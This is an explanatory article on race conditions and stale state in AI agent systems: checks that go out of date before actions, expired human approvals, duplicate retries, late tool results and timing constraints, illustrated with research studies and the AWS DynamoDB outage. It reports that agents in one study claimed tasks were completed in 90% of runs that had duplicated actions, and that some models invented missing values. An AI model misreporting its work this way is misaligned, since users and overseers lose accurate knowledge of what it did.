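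Jiang and colleagues then added a check immediately before each action. While the model reasoned, software in the browser logged changes to the page's text, structure and layout. If the log was still empty at the check, the action went ahead. Otherwise, the software cancelled the action and alerted the user.

Validation reduced the share of failed cases from 100% to 0% for a sample agent from OpenAI. Each case was run ten times and counted as a failure if even one run went wrong. Validation added less than 0.05 seconds to each action, while the model typically needed 5 to 15 seconds to choose one. A warning in the agent's instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

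### What depends on the model and what depends on delay

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so some of the TOCTOU-Bench results will not carry over to current agents. The detection rates and the effect of rewriting requests depend on how well the model reads tool descriptions and writes plans, and a newer model might do both better. The 56 vulnerable tasks come from the reference plans, so they would be the same for any model. The 0.07 seconds would also stay the same, because it is the time the software takes to make two calls in a row. The 1.70 seconds depends on the model's speed, and a model that reasons for longer before each call widens the gap.

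Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, isolated the effect of delay by having an agent click a balloon that drifted across the screen. When the screen froze while the model was thinking, the agent hit the balloon every time. When the balloon kept moving at 8 pixels a second, the agent always missed, even though it clicked before the deadline. Chen and Wang then left the model's answer and the moment of the click unchanged, but took the balloon's position from the latest image instead of the one the model had seen. The success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The model had made the right decision, and a more capable model with the same delay would also have missed.

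The model matters more when the information stays available and the agent has time to look again. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks in which a record changed after the agent had read it. An agent that keeps relying on the old value has made a stale read. In the clinic task, an appointment's location changed before the agent booked it, and in the insurance task, the payout limit changed before the agent approved a claim. The original page was always available, so the agent could have caught every change by going back to it.

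| Task and model | No help | Reminder and link to the page | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 correct | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 went back to the page without help in the insurance task but not in the clinic task. The wording may explain this, because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic instructions contained nothing similar. But wording can't be the whole explanation, since Sonnet 5 had the same insurance task and succeeded only once. There was only one run per task in each condition, and Gemini received its screenshots differently from the Claude models, so the table is not a fair ranking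 of the three.

Asking the agent to be careful had little effect in any of these studies. Rewritten requests removed two vulnerable plans out of 55, the warning about page updates had no effect, and a reminder with a link to the right page helped Opus 5 in two of 16 bookings. Showing the agent the current value worked far better. An operator's software should therefore fetch the value when the agent makes its decision, instead of relying on the agent to check.

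### Checking again just before acting

An obvious answer to all this is to check again just before acting. How well that works depends first on who does the checking. If the model has to look at the new state and decide again, its reasoning opens another gap as long as the one before. Chen and Wang compared three responses to a moving balloon, with 100 trials of each:

| Balloon's movement | Keep the planned click | Ask the model again | Update only the position |
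|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel a second | 100 hits | 100 hits | 100 hits |
| 2 pixels a second | 100 hits | 0 hits | 100 hits |
| 4 pixels a second | 0 hits | 0 hits | 100 hits |
| One jump of 96 pixels, then still | 0 hits | 99 hits | 100 hits |

When a balloon drifted at 2 pixels a second, the agent's original click would always have landed just inside it. Asking the model again before clicking more than doubled the delay, so the click always missed. A second decision helped only when the screen changed once and then stayed still. Updating the click's position without the model took about a thousandth of a second. However, Chen and Wang wrote a separate updating rule for each task, and such rules can't help when the decision itself is wrong. In another of their tasks, a trading signal reversed while the agent was thinking, and the agent would still have made the wrong trade even with the click's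 position corrected.

When software does the checking, the gap is much shorter but doesn't disappear. In the DynWeb study, it lasted about 0.13 seconds. Jiang and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which the page changed 13 seconds after the agent looked at it, around the time the agent usually finished reasoning. Two of those changes fell in the gap. When the page changed at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds after the agent looked, three out of 1,000 changes fell in the gap.

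Zheng and colleagues measured the same effect in a database. Their software read a record again, checked that the action was still safe, and then wrote the change as a separate step. When they deliberately placed a harmful change between the second check and the write, the unsafe write went through every time, as it did with no check. When other programs made changes at random times, the second check prevented almost all unsafe writes. Under one of the heaviest loads, 66% of writes were unsafe without a check, while the highest rate with one was 0.2% in any test.

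The gap model predicts roughly this result. Under that load, a change occurred during the 0.3-second pause in about 74% of attempts, which corresponds to about 4.5 changes a second. The second check and the write together took about 0.2 milliseconds, so the chance of a change between them was about 0.09%.

A rate this low is good enough for many purposes, such as posting a message, but it may not be for a large payment that an agent makes thousands of times a day. The gap closes completely only when the system that makes the change also checks the condition, in one atomic operation. Databases can do this, and Zheng and colleagues recorded no unsafe writes in 3,520 trials with such a check, provided that the condition covered the danger. Websites generally can't, but Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit a click with a precondition, and refuse the click if the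 precondition no longer held. No browser offers this as a general feature.

Checking again can also stop an agent when nothing is wrong. DynWeb's validation cancels an action after almost any change to the page's text or layout, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that rotating advertisements and similar updates will cause unnecessary stops. Their 0% failure rate doesn't count these stops, because a cancelled purchase isn't a bad purchase, even if the user still has no ticket. If a page updates at random every three seconds on average, an agent that reasons for ten seconds has only about a 4% chance of finishing before the page changes.

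Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, show the difference between harmless and harmful changes with a refund. An agent proposes to refund £80 to a customer, and its limit is £100. Before it pays, any of these could happen:

- The customer's display name changes. The refund is still right.
- The limit falls to £90. The refund is still right, because £80 is within the new limit.
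- The limit falls to £50. The agent must not pay.
- Another worker pays the refund. The agent must not pay again.

A rule that stops the agent after any change gets the last two cases right and the first two wrong. In simulated tests by Lyu and colleagues, this rule made the agent start again after all 84,000 harmless changes. Rechecking only the conditions behind the refund let all of those actions continue and still stopped every harmful one. However, the 84,000 changes were repetitions of a handful of cases, and the tests used conditions the researchers had written themselves and no language model. Zheng and colleagues found a similar contrast in their database, where stopping whenever the record's version number had changed blocked 80% of harmless changes, while checking the safety condition blocked none.

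Checking the actual condition only helps if someone has written down the right one. Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that their conditions left out, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use, and the check missed all five every time. In the shop, too, B could look at the marks again with no gap before B2 and would still delete last night's backup, because that backup has no mark.

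A second check by A is not much better. Suppose A checks for the backup again and begins A3 in a single atomic step, stopping if the backup is gone. This prevents harm in every order where B2 comes before A3, which reduces the number of unsafe orders from nine to four out of 21. In the remaining four, B2 comes between A3 and A4, which is probably where it falls in a typical run. The check can only establish that the backup exists at that moment, but A needs it to last until A4 passes.

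## Approvals and plans that are out of date when carried out

Many agent systems pause before a risky step and ask a person to approve it. Like any check, an approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it, and the delay can last hours because people are busy or away. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the times for one change to MewDesign, a commercial design product whose coding agents need a person's approval at several points. An agent wrote a plan at 05:17, and a person approved it at 08:03. Someone approved the finished code for testing at 13:52, and by 14:16 the new version was running and had passed its checks, almost nine hours after the agent wrote the plan. If something relevant to a plan changes just once a day on average, the chance of a change within nine hours is about 31%.

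An approval can go out of date because the world changes or because the plan changes. A third failure occurs when someone corrects the plan after some agents have begun the old one.

### When the world changes

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a company's software approves payment of an invoice, and then someone blocks the vendor. The agent's payment request still matches the approval in every detail, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the problem.

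*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often approvals expire in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and an online marketplace. At each step of a simulation, a controller proposed an action. The researchers approved it using a fixed rule, such as a requirement that the network be losing no more than 10% of its data packets. They then applied the same rule to the same action under the conditions eight steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals no longer held, depending on the system. A step has no fixed length (in a system that updates four times a second, eight steps take two seconds), so these rates can't be converted into a rate per hour.

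Longer delays didn't always change more of the rule's results. In the sensor network, the result changed for about 48% of all proposals after one step and about the same share after eight. In the marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. These figures also include proposals that went from unacceptable to acceptable, but they suggest that a time limit on approvals is more useful in some systems than in others.

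Shraga and colleagues therefore estimated a separate lifetime for each approval by dividing the distance from the limit by the recent average change per step. If packet loss is 6%, the limit is 10% and the loss has been changing by one percentage point a step, the approval lasts four steps. This method reduced expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, it did not lower the system's performance score, whereas a fixed time limit lowered the score from −960 to −1,200. They compared scores only in that network. A sudden jump can still make an approval expire sooner than estimated.

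### When the plan changes, or a correction arrives late

At MewDesign, a reviewer's comments led to a new version of the code at 14:59, less than an hour after the old version had passed its checks. The software cancelled the approval and test results because both were for the old version. At 15:56, an agent stopped because it found that the latest automated checks still referred to an earlier state of the project. A less strict system could easily have gone ahead, since the change had the same title, an approval and passing tests.

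Yang and colleagues call the third failure a "stale correction" and class it as a stale read. One agent broadcasts a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it. Their example is hypothetical, but much the same thing happened in the group-order experiments described earlier, where agents placed orders while relevant messages were still waiting.

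A correction that reaches only some of the agents can be worse than no correction. Suppose the shop's original plan had been for A to rely on last night's backup and B to delete only older ones. The main agent then decides that A should make a fresh backup and rely on that, and that B should delete last night's too. If only B receives the correction, it deletes the backup A is relying on.

| | B follows the old plan | B follows the new plan |
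|---|---|---|
| A follows the old plan | Safe | Unsafe: B deletes the backup A relies on |
| A follows the new plan | Safe, but frees less space | Safe |

The main agent can avoid the unsafe combination by correcting A first and waiting for A to confirm before writing to B. With ten agents, there are 1,024 combinations of old and new plans, so it is usually simpler to stop all ten, wait for each to confirm, and then send the new plan.

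Confirmation only works if the agents read their messages. *HGC* (2026), a design for company controls over agents, instead puts a check at the point where software sends a request to an outside system. The check blocks requests from any agent whose authority has lapsed, even if the agent never learned of the change.

### The DynamoDB outage

In October 2025, an out-of-date check caused a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. The programs involved were ordinary automation, not AI agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how it happened.

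DynamoDB is an AWS database service. To reach it, a customer's software looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, and gets back the addresses of machines that can handle the request. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect, so that the system keeps working if one fails. The outage developed as follows:

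1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It was, and the Enactor didn't check again.
2. The Enactor ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
4. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it everywhere.
5. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
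6. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional entry and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
7. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every address from the entry.

The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. The trouble began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am the next day, but problems in other AWS services continued until that afternoon.

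The Enactors made each update as an atomic transaction, so an entry always held one complete plan. That plan could be out of date, because the check that it was the newest took place long before the write.

A simplified version with a single DNS entry shows which orders matter. The slow Enactor checks its plan and then writes it, while the fast one checks, writes and cleans up. These five steps can interleave in ten ways.

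| When the slow Enactor acts | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and writes before the fast one writes | 3 | The newer plan replaces the older one |
| Checks before the fast one writes, then writes before the clean-up | 2 | The clean-up deletes the plan in use |
| Checks before the fast one writes, then writes after the clean-up | 2 | It tries to apply a deleted plan |
| Checks after the fast one writes | 3 | The check fails and it stops |

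In the second row, the slow Enactor's write falls between the fast one's write and the clean-up, as it did in the outage.

An analyst applying the guide word "late" to the write would have asked whether it could happen after the plan had stopped being the newest. Applying "too long" to the whole round of updates would have suggested how that could happen. "After" and "before" would then have led the analyst to the two pairs of steps that mattered, because the slow Enactor's write came after the fast Enactor's write and before the fast Enactor's clean-up.

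To find those pairs, a reviewer would have had to compare the Enactor's procedure with a second copy of itself running at a different speed. The procedure looks sensible when read once from top to bottom. It checks that the plan is newer, applies it, then deletes the old ones. The problem is easier to see in hindsight, and AWS calls the interaction between the two Enactors unlikely, so a review team might have raised the possibility and dismissed it.

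AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide after the outage. It said it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

### Approvals that carry their conditions

An approval is often just a "yes" attached to a description of an action. Several designs from 2026 also store the conditions for using the approval, and have software check them. At MewDesign, an approval is valid only if a trusted person gave it for this target, this action and the current version, and it is unused and unexpired. Zhang and colleagues' system also marks an approval as used before the first change takes effect, so a program that crashes halfway through a payment can't use the same approval to pay again. Shraga and colleagues add a fallback for lapsed approvals.

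For the shop's migration, an approval along these lines might contain the following.

| Part of the approval | Content for the shop |
|---|---|
| Exact plan | Version 3 of A's list, including the commands that A3 will run |
| What the plan relied on | The customer table's structure at 09:00, and last night's backup |
| Expiry | A must start A2 by 16:00 |
| Fresh check | Immediately before A3, confirm that the backup still exists |
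| Number of uses | One |
| Fallback | If a condition fails, end any pause in customer writes and report which condition it was |

The expiry applies to starting A2 because stopping partway can do harm. If the whole approval expired at 16:00 and A had just finished A3, A would have to leave an untested table in place, and customers couldn't save changes until the pause ended. As Shraga and colleagues point out, doing nothing isn't always safe. Even with this approval, B has to wait for A's message before deleting anything.

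*Right to History* (2026) describes another design for controlling agents. After a person approves an action, the system runs all its checks on the action again, because the agent's permissions may have changed in the meantime. If a time limit is set and nobody answers within it, the system treats the request as rejected.

There is still little evidence on how well such approvals work in practice. Pang and colleagues, who all work for MewDesign, examined records from about three days, in which five code changes reached the point of needing approval for a test release. Three went ahead and two stopped. The researchers acknowledge that a short gap remains between the check and the use. The strictness can also delay approval. Someone first replied to the 05:17 plan at 05:59 with the right approval phrase, but the software didn't accept the reply because it included other text. The valid approval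 came two hours later.

### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp, has a simpler version of such an approval. Engineers describe the servers and other cloud resources they want, and Terraform compares the description with its record of what exists, called the state. It produces a plan of what to create, change or delete. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, an engineer can save this plan for colleagues to review. The saved file includes the description, the software versions and the earlier state. When someone applies the plan, Terraform makes only the listed changes and doesn't ask for approval again.

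The state carries a serial number, which goes up whenever Terraform records a change, and an identifier called the lineage, which stays the same for one series of records. A reply in kansberry's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that Terraform copies both into the saved plan. Before applying the plan, Terraform compares them with the values in the latest state, and it refuses to apply the plan if either differs.

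This test prevents a lot of trouble, but it compares only Terraform's records. If someone changes a server by hand and Terraform hasn't recorded it, the serial number stays the same and the old plan passes. The test can also reject a plan unnecessarily, because a recorded change to one server invalidates a plan that concerns only another.

The protection also depends on applying the saved file itself. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* describes a workflow in which people review a preview that Terraform can't apply, then start a new run. If the infrastructure has changed since the preview, Terraform may make changes nobody reviewed. HashiCorp advises teams to approve runs promptly and prevent changes from outside the automated process.

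Applying one plan invalidates every other plan made from the same state. HashiCorp's *Run modes and options* explains that the company's hosted service discards such plans automatically and may also discard any that nobody confirms within a few weeks. HashiCorp recommends having only one plan awaiting approval at a time, which can save reviewers a lot of rereading. If ten plans are waiting and a reviewer reads them all before applying one, the other nine become invalid, and Terraform has to produce them again for the reviewer to reread. If this continues until all ten are applied, the reviewer will have read 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 plans, compared with ten if the plans are produced and approved one at a time.

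### How agent products handle approvals that wait

OpenAI's kit for building agents lets a developer mark a tool as needing approval. The *Human-in-the-loop* guide explains that the run pauses when the agent calls such a tool, and that the developer can save the run in a database and resume it much later. An ordinary approval applies only to one specific tool call.

OpenAI's guide advises storing a version number for the agent's instructions and software with approvals that "may sit for a while", so that the run resumes with compatible code. But the guide doesn't include an expiry time for approvals or a fresh check of the facts behind them. One of its examples is a tool that cancels a customer's order. If an agent asks on Friday to cancel an order, the order ships on Saturday and a manager approves the request on Monday, OpenAI's kit will still call the tool. The developer has to write a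 check for whether the order has shipped.

A developer can also let a person approve in advance every later use of a tool in the same run. OpenAI stores that decision with the paused run, so it still applies after a long break. This saves a lot of clicking, but the person is approving calls whose details don't exist yet. The coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex also distinguish between approving one action and giving permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

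### The cost of asking people again

An agent can renew an old approval by asking again, but people who see too many requests may stop reading them. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases by turning the prompts off.

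Tiredness is only part of the problem. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people had to approve actions as they came up. Each saw only seven actions that went beyond the agent's task, yet together they accepted 96 of these 238 actions (40.3%). More prompts would probably not have helped them much.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, after which the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When software sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% of actions it scored as riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the rate of tiring rather than measuring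 it, so the simulation shows only that extra reviews can backfire if people tire in roughly this way. Under the same assumption, a reviewer on the 55th reading of those Terraform plans would have a 40% chance of catching a dangerous one.

Asking for approval again also takes time, and the plan can go out of date during the new review. By the earlier formula, with w now the length of a review, the chance of finishing before the next change is e^(−rw), so it takes e^(rw) reviews on average before one finishes with the plan still current. A ten-minute review has to be done about 1.2 times on average if changes come once an hour, and about 7.4 times if they come every five minutes.

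These are good reasons not to ask a person again after every delay or change, but they don't justify using old approvals without checking them. In Shraga and colleagues' simulations, at least three-quarters of approvals still held after eight steps, so asking again each time would have wasted most of the reviewer's attention. Software can test the stored conditions each time and ask a person again only when one fails.

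If the new request shows what has changed, the person doesn't have to read the whole plan again. Terraform has no direct way to do this. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user whose plan had gone out of date after a couple of days asked what was different. The suggested workaround was to print the old and new plans as text and compare the two files.

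## Steps that take too long: late results, retries and expired time limits

Any tool call, like a human approval, may take longer than the plan allows. When a call does, the agent has to keep waiting, go on without the result or try again, and any of these can cause harm.

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer £40. The agent's software waits 30 seconds, receives no reply and reports a timeout. There are three possibilities:

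| What happened to the request | What the agent finds if it looks now | Charges after one retry |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran | No charge | 1 |
| It ran, but the reply got lost | One charge | 2 |
| It is still on its way and will run later | No charge | 2 |

Checking for an existing charge before retrying prevents a double charge if the first request succeeded but the reply got lost. But if the agent finds no charge, it can't tell whether the request failed or is still on its way.

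### When a retry acts twice

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on this problem, using six simulated services such as billing, email and ticketing. Li's software caused faults at chosen moments and recorded every action that took effect, so a double charge counted even if the agent refunded it later. Li classed six of the models as frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This is how often those six repeated an action:

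| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action ran, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The action ran, but the service reported an error | 8% |
| The request was still on its way and ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

Lost replies caused little trouble because, before retrying, these models nearly always checked whether the original request had run. Checking didn't help when the original request was delayed and had not run yet. Capability made some difference in these cases, since GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of delayed requests and Opus 5.5 duplicated 68%. Capability made no difference when the network delivered a request twice, because the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to act.

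Li proves that checking whether the original request has run isn't enough to prevent duplicates. Suppose an agent always completes the task within T minutes when the original never runs, which it can do only by sending a new request. If the original instead takes longer than T minutes to run, the agent sees the same thing during those T minutes as it would if the original never ran. It therefore sends a new request, and the original later runs as well.

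The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest time a request can take. When every delayed request ran after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even software that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes.

The duplicate rate was lower for actions the agent couldn't look up (13%) than for those it could (about 30%). Without a lookup, the frontier models usually asked a human operator what had happened. When a lookup was available, they relied on it, even though it couldn't show a request that hadn't run yet. The operator in Li's simulation always knew what had happened, but real staff may not.

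These rates may be higher in everyday use, because each task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates of delayed requests rose from 58% to 71%. Users also can't rely on the agent's report, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

Many programs retry automatically after a timeout, without involving the model. When Li added automatic retries for four of the models, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

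### Idempotent actions and request keys

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the customer's credit limit to £500" is idempotent, while "raise the limit by £100" is not. In the shop's plan, repeating a request to pause customer writes for 20 minutes would restart the 20 minutes, but repeating a request to pause them until 14:21 would change nothing.

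An idempotent step is safe to repeat immediately, but a late repeat can still do harm. If a delayed copy of "set the limit to £500" arrives after someone has lowered the limit to £200, it puts the old limit back.

Charges and emails are not naturally idempotent, so some services accept a request key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The service stores each key with the result of the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without acting again. This works even if the original request arrives after the retry, as long as the service keeps keys for longer than a request can take to arrive.

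In Li's simulation, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. When Li changed the services so that all eleven did, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's key caused a duplicate.

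Software should choose the key, because some models choose badly. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". The Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time.

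Software can get keys wrong too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key calculated from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. Suppose the windows are ten minutes long and the software recalculates the key for each attempt. A request at 14:09:50 and its retry at 14:10:20 then have different keys, so the service charges the customer twice. With 30 seconds between attempts, this would affect about 5% of retries. A customer who deliberately places the same order twice within the same window, on the other hand, will get only one. It is safer to create a random key when the agent first decides to act, store it, and attach it to every attempt.

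### What continues after a "cancelled" step

When an agent gives up on a call, it stops waiting, but the work can continue. Stopping the work takes another request, which can also arrive late or fail. Undoing what is already finished takes a further request.

Suppose the main agent cancels subagent A three minutes into A3, the change to the customer table. A will never run the test in A4 or resume customer writes in A5. But the database has already received the command to change the table and may keep running it. Customer writes also stay paused until the 20 minutes are up. If the main agent now starts a replacement for A, the replacement may begin changing the table while the old command is still running.

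The main agent should therefore treat a cancelled step as still running until the database confirms that the step has stopped. It also needs a plan for whatever A left unfinished, which here means checking the table before letting customers change it.

Cancellation can also stop work that the agent still needs. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling task in which the main agent gave its final answer while a subagent still had a set of plans to deliver. This ended the run and automatically cancelled the subagent, so the plans never arrived. A join would have prevented this mistake, and the same model passed when the software held back all the results until every subagent had finished.

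### Going on without a result

Many results arrive late. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models cope with this. Each of the 712 cases contained two or three separate tasks, and the result of a tool call could come back a turn or more after the agent made it. The agent could work on another task while it waited, but it couldn't take a step that needed the missing result. In one task, the agent had to fetch a user's posts and comment on the one about ethics, which it couldn't identify until the posts arrived.

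The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, succeeded in 38.06% of cases. A case counted as a success only if every task in it succeeded, and GPT-4.1 completed about 67% of the individual tasks. If tasks succeeded independently at that rate, it would complete 45% of pairs and 30% of sets of three, or about 36% of the actual mix. The overall score is therefore low mostly because several tasks must all succeed in each case.

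The most important failure was that weaker models made the next call in a task before the result it needed had arrived, sometimes inventing the missing value. Some models also worked on the last task in the list and neglected the earlier ones, or used a tool from a different task, such as booking a flight while processing data.

Longer delays usually lowered scores, but not always. With a fixed delay of two turns, GPT-4.1's score fell to 26.4%, while the score of Alibaba's Qwen-Max rose from 25.6% to 30.8%.

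The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5, from August 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. A more recent test by Zeng and colleagues covers nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but not the strongest models of autumn 2026. In each of 200 tasks, a main agent received results from several subagents while it kept working. Some results were late, out of date or repeated, and some subagents failed.

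On average, the models completed 26.0% of tasks when results arrived one at a time and 29.7% when they all arrived together at the end. All nine models did worse when results arrived one at a time, by 1 to 6 percentage points. But this difference is small compared with the average failure rate, which was over 70% either way, so most failures probably had other causes.

Zeng and colleagues also scored how the main agent responded to one result in each task. An agent earned points for making the necessary changes, leaving valid work alone, avoiding harmful side effects and checking what it had done. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest among the models, with 45.1 out of 100, while programs written with knowledge of the right response scored at least 96. The models did worst when a report arrived twice, averaging 8.6. The scores are low partly because an agent that finished before the result arrived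 scored zero.

Results can also arrive in the wrong order. In one of the tasks, the agent had saved an agreement to buy something for $42 when an older offer came in. An agent that assumes the last message to arrive has the newest information would replace the agreement with the old offer. Software can prevent this by numbering requests and attaching the number to each result, so that an old result can't replace a newer one.

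Most systems deliver results only between turns, so a model that is reasoning when a result arrives has to finish reasoning without it. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a model take in new information while it reasons. Alibaba's Qwen models could use a correction sent this way, but they were less accurate the later it arrived. With images, the model had sometimes already answered when the correction arrived.

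### Tracking which calls depend on which

If models tend to go on too soon, software can do the waiting for them. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, built a system called AsyncFC that immediately answers each tool call with a future, a placeholder for the result. The model can use the future in its next call as if it were the real value, and AsyncFC holds that call back until the value arrives. An agent might make these four calls in quick succession:

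1. Find last night's backup. AsyncFC returns the future f1.
2. Copy f1 to a second disk. AsyncFC returns f2.
3. Check that f2 is complete.
4. Fetch today's sales figures.

The first and last calls can start immediately, while the copy waits for f1 and the check waits for f2. If the copy fails, AsyncFC cancels the check and lets the call for the sales figures continue. It then reports which call failed and which it cancelled. The check had not started, so there is nothing to undo. But if the copy only timed out, it may still appear later.

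Two calls can also conflict without passing a value between them, for example if both write to the same file. Developers can label each tool with what it reads and writes, and AsyncFC runs conflicting calls in the order the model made them. It treats an unlabelled tool as able to read or write anything, so it runs that tool's calls in order too.

Feng and colleagues compared the time and success rate of several kinds of work with and without AsyncFC:

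| Work | Model | Speed-up | Success without AsyncFC | Success with AsyncFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.40× | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Web searches | GPT-4o | 1.26× | 54.8% | 53.2% |
| Questions needing several facts | GPT-4o | 1.24× | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The bug-fixing result is the most convincing because it comes from 300 ordinary tasks and a recent model. For the other two, Feng and colleagues combined tasks in pairs so there would be something to run in parallel. The differences in success are small enough to be due to chance.

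The possible gain depends on the work. If the model spends M seconds generating text, the tools take T seconds in total, and the longest chain of dependent calls takes C seconds, the greatest possible speed-up is

(M + T) / max(M, C)

With M = 60, T = 90 and C = 50, this gives 150 / 60, or 2.5 times. A model could reach this only if it never had to stop and read a result before choosing its next call.

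That requirement matters for safety as well as speed. In the shop's plan, A1 checks the backup and A2 pauses customer writes. A2 doesn't use any value from A1, and the two steps touch different things, so AsyncFC wouldn't make A2 wait. The same goes for A3. But A shouldn't run A2 or A3 if the backup is incomplete. AsyncFC has a function that waits for a result, but the shop would still depend on the model to call it. And if A1 runs normally and reports an incomplete backup, that isn't an error, so AsyncFC wouldn't cancel anything.

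### A 20-minute pause for a change that may take 25

The shop's plan has a problem with duration as well as order. A3 has to finish changing the table before the 20-minute pause ends, but the change takes between 10 and 25 minutes. If P is the time the pause starts, S the time A3 starts and E the time A3 ends, all in minutes, the plan has these constraints:

- S − P ≥ 0, because A3 starts after the pause does
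- E − P ≤ 20, because A3 must end before the pause does
- 10 ≤ E − S ≤ 25, because that is how long the change takes

*Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) gives a general method for checking whether a set of timing constraints can all be met. Its simple temporal network is a set of moments with minimum and maximum gaps between pairs of them. Each of these limits can be written as "this time minus that time is at most some number". In a loop of constraints, every time appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so adding the constraints together cancels the times and leaves the requirement that the numbers add up to at least zero. If the numbers in any loop add up to less than zero, no timetable can satisfy all the constraints. Otherwise a timetable exists, and a computer can find one quickly.

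The loop that matters for the shop is

(E − P) + (P − S) + (S − E) ≤ 20 + 0 − 10

The left side is 0 and the right side is 10, so there is no contradiction. The method also produces limits for the plan, under which A3 should start at most 10 minutes after the pause begins and last at most 20 minutes. A reviewer could easily take this as evidence that the plan works.

The agent can choose when A3 starts but not how long it lasts. If the change takes 25 minutes, the last number in the loop becomes −25, and the right side adds up to −5. A3 then ends five minutes too late even if it starts the moment the pause begins, so no start time is safe for every possible duration.

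If every duration from 10 to 25 minutes is equally likely, A3 will overrun the pause one time in three. If the agent spends a minute reasoning between A2 and A3, the chance rises to 40%.

Researchers extended these networks to cover steps like A3. *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (2012) explains that the agent starts such a step but can only observe when it ends. A plan can then be controllable in three ways:

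- **Strongly:** one timetable, fixed in advance, works for every duration.
- **Dynamically:** the agent can always succeed by deciding as it goes, based on what has already finished.
- **Weakly:** some timetable works for each set of durations, but the agent may need to know the durations in advance to choose it.

The shop's plan isn't controllable in any of these ways, because a 25-minute change breaks it even if the agent knows about it beforehand. Either the pause has to be longer or the change shorter. A pause of 30 minutes would cover the longest change and leave up to five minutes for reasoning and the test in A4.

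Suppose the shop makes the pause 30 minutes long and also wants customer writes to resume within five minutes of A3 ending. No fixed time for A5 would work, because A3 could end at any point in a 15-minute range. But an agent that sees A3 end can run the test and then A5 straight away, if the test is short enough. The plan is then dynamically controllable but not strongly controllable. Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) consider dynamic controllability the most useful kind and showed that a computer can check for it efficiently.

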